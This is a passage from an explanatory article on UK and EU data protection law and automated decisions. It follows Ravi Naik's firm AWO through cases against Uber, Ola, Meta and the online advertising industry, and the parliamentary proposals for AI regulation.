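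British courts may take account of these rulings but do not have to follow them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in the UK with Articles 22A to 22D, with effect from 5 February 2026. A controller can now make significant decisions by machine on almost any lawful basis, including its own legitimate interests. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The controller must still tell people about the decision and let them respond to it, get a human to intervene, and contest it.

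The Act clarifies that a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so having a manager approve whatever the computer recommends should not be enough to escape the rules. But people in Britain may now have to contest decisions that Article 22 would have prohibited. The EU may loosen its rule too. Under the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

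Naik seems to have said little in public about these safeguards. He did not mention Article 22 in his 2025 evidence, although he came close to describing its purpose when he said that clients need to know "why a decision was reached", how it affected them and what rights they have. This may be because his best-known cases are about profiling for advertising and political campaigns, where it is hard to point to a single decision with serious consequences. EU regulators accept in their guidance that targeted ads can sometimes have a significant enough effect, such as when a lender repeatedly advertises expensive loans to someone in financial difficulty. A gambling addict who receives offers from a bookmaker might make a similar argument.

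### What the Uber and Ola drivers won

Dismissal is a much clearer case of a significant decision. James Farrar, a former Uber driver, founded the non-profit Worker Info Exchange to help drivers find out how apps manage them. With a drivers' union, it supported two groups that sued Uber and its rival Ola in Amsterdam. Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, examines the results in *Data Laws at Work* (2025).

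Three drivers whom Ola had dismissed wanted to see their "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles, and to learn how the company allocated trips. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the fraud score was itself an automated decision, because it affected the drivers significantly. It ordered Ola to disclose its most important criteria and the role they played. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly about SCHUFA eight months later.

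Ola listed factors it used to allocate trips, such as a driver's cancellation history, distance from the passenger and fraud score, but did not say how much each counted. One advocate described the data Ola supplied as "horse shit". Eight Uber drivers also won the right to an explanation of how the company set their pay and matched them with passengers, after the court rejected Uber's claim to trade secrecy. When Dubal's essay appeared in January 2025, Uber still had not given them adequate information and was paying them penalties instead.

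Dubal concludes that these victories did little to stop arbitrary dismissals or unpredictable pay. She argues that data protection law treats workers like consumers, who can walk away from a service they dislike, when most workers cannot afford to leave a job. She adds that an explanation is of limited use when the software keeps changing and rates drivers against one another. Farrar told her, "We understand the logic and then the rule changes." This is a practical version of the objection that individual rights do not suit systems that sort people into groups.

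She acknowledges that access requests have helped individual drivers get their jobs back, and that evidence of how closely an app controls its drivers can help them prove they are entitled to employment rights. But she wants legislators to go beyond transparency and ban the use of automated systems to set wages or dismiss people.

The Dutch data protection authority has since shown that Article 22 can do more when a regulator enforces it. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the case began with a complaint that a French human rights group made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had, without any human involvement, suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings.

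Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber said it would appeal. Uber denies that it automated permanent removals and says its policies include human review and a chance to contest decisions. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, and the authority accepts that Uber has stopped it.

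The fine came six years after the complaint, and none of the money goes to the drivers. But the authority treated Uber's dismissal of drivers by software as prohibited, not just unexplained, which is close to the kind of law Dubal wants. Britain has moved the other way with the 2025 Act, which lets a company use software to remove a driver if it tells the driver and offers a human review afterwards.

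## How AWO combines litigation with policy work

Unlike the drivers who challenged Uber, most people with a grievance about an algorithm have no union or non-profit behind them. AWO set out to offer them a law firm. According to Luminate's *Introducing a new data rights agency*, Luminate began talking to the team about two years before the launch, after the Guardian's revelations about Cambridge Analytica. It funded a consultant to develop the business model and then gave AWO a grant. The firm spent six months building a client base before it launched publicly in 2020.

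AWO brings legal claims, gives compliance advice and does public policy work. The claims include individual cases, challenges to government policy, and lawsuits over the misuse of many people's data. Luminate expected the consultancy to offer affordable advice to non-profits and democratic institutions, and the policy side to research subjects such as surveillance, online content and the use of data in elections. In July 2025, the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights said when introducing Naik that he also advised regulators, unions and technology companies.

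Litigation can help AWO's policy work by showing how systems operate. Naik told the committee that disclosure, when each side hands over relevant documents, is often illuminating because it reveals the chain of companies involved. But English court rules generally forbid a party to use those documents outside the case until they have come up at a public hearing, and O'Carroll's claim against Meta settled before trial. Naik could speak to the committee only "in the abstract" about cases still before the courts.

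Luminate thought AWO differed from the other litigation it funded. Strategic litigators look for cases that could change the law or help a campaign, whereas AWO would take on people who thought they had a case and find out how far the law could protect them. RTM, the gambler who sued Sky Bet, fits this description. David Carroll and Tanya O'Carroll fit it less well, since both already worked on technology and their cases each raised a point of law that mattered to millions of other people. A small firm probably has to choose some clients for the importance of their cases, especially as Luminate also hoped the model would pay for itself and other firms would copy it.

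noyb, which complained about ChatGPT and Max Schrems's birthday, is closer to the strategic model. It is a non-profit that relies on donations and membership fees, and it mostly complains to regulators, although Naik told Carroll in the Carroll and Hendrix podcast that it goes to court where it can. A complaint costs the person nothing, but the regulator then controls the pace. AWO complains to regulators too, but it can also take a client's claim to court, where a judge has to decide it unless the parties settle.

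### What it costs to enforce a right

Naik told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that suing a private company to uphold one's rights, without seeking damages, costs "seven-figure sums". A lawyer who works for free does not solve this, because English courts usually order the loser to pay most of the winner's costs. Naik said the saddest part of his work was telling people with good cases that "it's not our costs you have to worry about". Few people would risk a million pounds for a sum like the £15,000 that Thomson Reuters paid Azzam Tamimi over his World-Check profile.

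Luminate had expected AWO to bring mass claims, which could spread the cost. In 2021 the Supreme Court made such claims much harder in *Lloyd v Google*. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, wanted to claim compensation for about four million iPhone users at once, without showing how Google's tracking had affected each of them. The court held that he could not get it that way under the Data Protection Act 1998. A solicitor can still sign up claimants one by one, but this is expensive when each claim is small.

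Legal aid is no help against most companies. Naik told the committee that most people would get it if a government body had breached their human rights, but this overstates how many would qualify, since legal aid is means-tested and many people earn too much. He is right that a public body is easier to challenge, because a judge can review how it reached a decision. He said he had worked on a matter involving the Gangs Matrix, a police database that ranked people by their supposed likelihood of belonging to a gang. Some of his other clients have been victims of revenge pornography. The people who publish it often hide behind offshore companies, and Naik said that legal action can provoke them into publishing more.

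Companies also cite trade secrecy when they refuse to explain their systems. Naik called this "often a smokescreen", because anyone can download the underlying models from sites such as Hugging Face. This is true of some models, but the leading American companies don't release their best ones. A downloaded model also doesn't show what a bank or an employer used it for, or whose data they gave it.

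A regulator can demand to see these things, but Naik thinks most regulators have too little money and technical skill. He told Carroll in the Carroll and Hendrix podcast that they are also reluctant to take on large technology companies, which can use procedure to slow them down. A year later, he told a committee of MPs and peers that the Gambling Commission has a narrow remit but has to oversee an industry full of algorithms it may not understand. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none is dedicated to it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* describes a hearing in February 2026 at which regulators warned the same committee that new legal powers would not be enough without more funding and closer cooperation.

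### The advertising technology complaint

Naik's longest dispute with the ICO began with the auctions that decide which ads people see online. When someone opens a web page, the site or an advertising exchange sends companies a "bid request", which can include what the person is reading, roughly where they are, and identifiers for their device. The companies bid in a fraction of a second and the winner shows its ad, but the losing bidders also receive the data.

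In September 2018 Jim Killock, director of the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, and Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, complained to the ICO with Naik as their solicitor. Johnny Ryan, of the browser company Brave, complained in Ireland at the same time. The complaints were against Google and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade body, which set the rules for most of these auctions. The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data secure, and the complainants argued that nobody could do so after broadcasting it to hundreds of companies. The same argument applied to everyone else whose data was broadcast in this way.

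The ICO agreed with much of this. In June 2019 it reported that companies in these auctions were using sensitive data unlawfully, because they lacked explicit consent, and were sharing detailed profiles without people's knowledge. It gave the industry six months to change. In January 2020 it welcomed promises from Google and the trade body's British arm, and in May it paused its investigation because of the pandemic. That autumn it told Killock and Veale that it had closed their complaint.

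The complainants asked a tribunal to make the ICO act. The ICO resumed its investigation in January 2021, but in November the Upper Tribunal ruled that tribunals can only make the ICO deal with a complaint, not review the substance of its answer. In a separate case in 2023, the Court of Appeal held that the ICO does not have to reach a conclusion on the merits of every complaint. Someone who disagrees with the ICO can apply for judicial review, but then they face the legal costs they avoided by complaining to the ICO. The ICO seems never to have fined Google or the trade body over the auctions, or ordered them to change how the auctions work.

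Belgium's regulator went further on related complaints from Ryan and others. In February 2022 it fined IAB Europe, the trade body's European association, €250,000 over the system that many websites use to record consent to such advertising. In May 2025 a Brussels court annulled the decision on procedural grounds but upheld the fine. The auctions still take place across Europe.

The British complaint is good evidence for Naik's view of regulators, because the ICO had found serious breaches and still did not stop them. The ICO was more useful in O'Carroll's case, where a judge was due to decide and the ICO only had to give its opinion of the law.

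### Testing the law on imaginary cases

Much of AWO's policy work consists of legal studies. Naik wrote one before the firm launched, *Political Campaigning: The Law, the Gaps and the Way Forward* (2019), for the Oxford Technology and Elections Commission. Under British law, the ICO oversees how campaigns use data and the Electoral Commission oversees how they spend money, but neither checks whether a political ad is true. In the 2024 Carroll and Hendrix podcast, Naik told Carroll that political ads should carry a watermark showing their source and whether they were authentic, but he thought marking everything an AI system produces might be unworkable.

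For a 2023 study, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London think tank, asked AWO how Britain should regulate AI. Naik recalled replying that nobody would read a report on that, and suggesting that they test the law on hypothetical cases. The published study appears to have three cases, the number Naik gave in 2024, though he said four in 2025. In them, an employer manages its staff with AI, a lender uses biometric AI to assess mortgage applicants, and a government department uses a chatbot to advise people on benefits.

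AWO's lawyers considered which laws applied to each case and how realistic it would be for someone to use them. They put the results in a table, with green for good protection and red for bad. Naik showed it to the Joint Committee on Human Rights and pointed out that it had "a lot of red" and little green. A year earlier he had told Carroll that the same study had found "quite a lot of protection". Both descriptions could be accurate, because many laws apply to AI but people have few practical ways of enforcing them. The mortgage applicant is better off than most, since the Financial Ombudsman can investigate a lender's decision for free, and Naik thought the Ombudsman could get them a good outcome.

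A study like this can deal with harms that nobody has yet taken to court, and all its findings can be published. But the ratings are predictions by lawyers whose firm has long complained about how hard these rights are to enforce, so a different firm might have rated some items differently.

AWO also analysed the law for the institute's 2025 report on AI assistants, which advise people or act on their behalf. Data rights may be poorly suited to some of the harm these assistants could do. An assistant might steer someone towards a bad decision without holding any false information about them. Because the person made the decision, there would also be no automated decision to contest.

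### Harm to people whose data nobody used

The legal tools in Naik's cases all depend on personal data about the person complaining. Connected by Data, a British group that wants communities to have more say over data, commissioned AWO to examine what happens to people harmed by algorithms that don't use their personal data. In *Does the law allow non data subjects to challenge algorithmic harms?*, the group's founder, Jeni Tennison, describes the three scenarios AWO analysed. In the first, a police force uses old crime records to decide where to send patrols, and so carries out more stops and searches in neighbourhoods it already polices heavily. In the second, a train company uses historic data to set surge prices that disadvantage passengers. In the third, a social media company removes legitimate posts, at the expense of people who want to read LGBTQ+ or non-English content.

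An access request would be little use to someone the police stopped because of where they lived. The software had made a decision about a neighbourhood rather than a person, and the records behind the patrols might not mention them. AWO found that people in this position have less protection, and that there are gaps in protection where the harm is indirect and spread among many people, as it often is when a system is biased. Equality law or industry-specific rules might help, but people often do not know that an automated system was involved, and the law restricts who can bring a claim.

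This goes further than the earlier objection that profiling compares people with one another, because someone whom a company has profiled at least has a profile to ask for. Some campaigners therefore want collective data rights, which a community could use without showing that the data was about any particular member. Tennison reports two objections. Asaf Lubin, a legal scholar, warns of "unjust collectives" that put the majority's interests above the minority's. Others doubt that new rights are necessary when people can already use equality, consumer, employment and public law. AWO found that these laws are hard to use in practice, which weakens the second objection but does not prove that a new right is the answer. Parliament could instead make companies disclose more about their systems and let more organisations sue under the existing laws.

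Naik said in 2024 that AWO had begun advising large national unions on how workers could assert their rights over automated monitoring. A union can compare what many members learn from their access requests and see patterns that one worker would miss.

AWO was also advising the Serpentine, a London gallery, on an exhibition for which two artists recorded choirs around Britain and trained an AI system on their voices. Visitors could use the system to make their own choral music. The gallery asked AWO to help build the singers' rights into the project from the start, and experimented with a data trust, in which a trustee looks after the recordings for the choirs as a group. Naik told Carroll that the gallery was in effect in the same position as OpenAI when OpenAI builds a model, and that the project proved "Human rights can support innovation".

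The trust shows that a developer can ask people before using their data. But the choirs knew they were contributing and could discuss the terms, and the gallery had no competitors to beat. A company that trains a model on billions of web pages would struggle even to identify everyone whose data it was using. The trust would not have helped the man in the heavily policed neighbourhood either, because he had contributed nothing to the data.

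### The reforms Naik put to Parliament

In July 2025 Naik recommended four of the Ada Lovelace Institute's 18 proposals to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. One would create an AI ombudsman, which he compared to the Financial Ombudsman, to hear individual complaints. Another would give regulators a legal basis for working together. A third would give regulators powers to examine a system's possible harms before anyone deployed it, with a focus on the developer. The fourth would require companies that operate or sell foundation models in Britain (general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT) to report on how the models work.

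These proposals would move much of the work from individuals to public bodies. Naik said that regulators need the power and skill to look inside AI systems, and that it "cannot be incumbent on individuals to take such action." He still sees a role for individual claims. When the chair asked what he would put in an AI bill, he chose clear definitions and easier redress. He also suggested that automation could make rights cheaper to use, for example by sending companies objections and erasure requests on people's behalf.

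Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was similarly doubtful about what individuals can do, telling the same inquiry that the ways of exercising data rights would not work for most people, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its findings on 14 September 2026 and called for an AI bill. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) sets out the main proposals. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval in advance, and companies would have to say when and how they were using AI that could significantly affect people. A single independent regulator would oversee all this. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the regulator would have the power to pull systems off the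 market. The committee also wants to strengthen the UK GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, which Parliament voted to loosen in 2025.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights adopted something close to three of the four proposals, though it would create a new regulator, whereas Naik had mainly discussed helping the existing ones. His influence is hard to measure because the committee held ten hearings and received more than 70 written submissions, and other witnesses wanted similar things. The committee was less specific about redress. People could take their concerns to the new regulator, but the committee's announcement does not mention an ombudsman to settle disputes or any change to the cost of going to court. Those measures could matter more than advance approval to someone who has already lost a job or a mortgage.

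The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has since also taken up some of the same problems. Its *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists pre-release safety evidence, mandatory incident reporting, and liability and redress among the gaps in British regulation.

The government had promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in July 2024, but had not introduced a bill by the time the human rights committee reported. It then missed its 14 November 2026 deadline for replying to the committee. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December, campaigners urged the prime minister to introduce a bill and create an independent regulator with enough money and power to hold companies to account. They included Jim Killock, who had complained to the ICO about online advertising eight years earlier.
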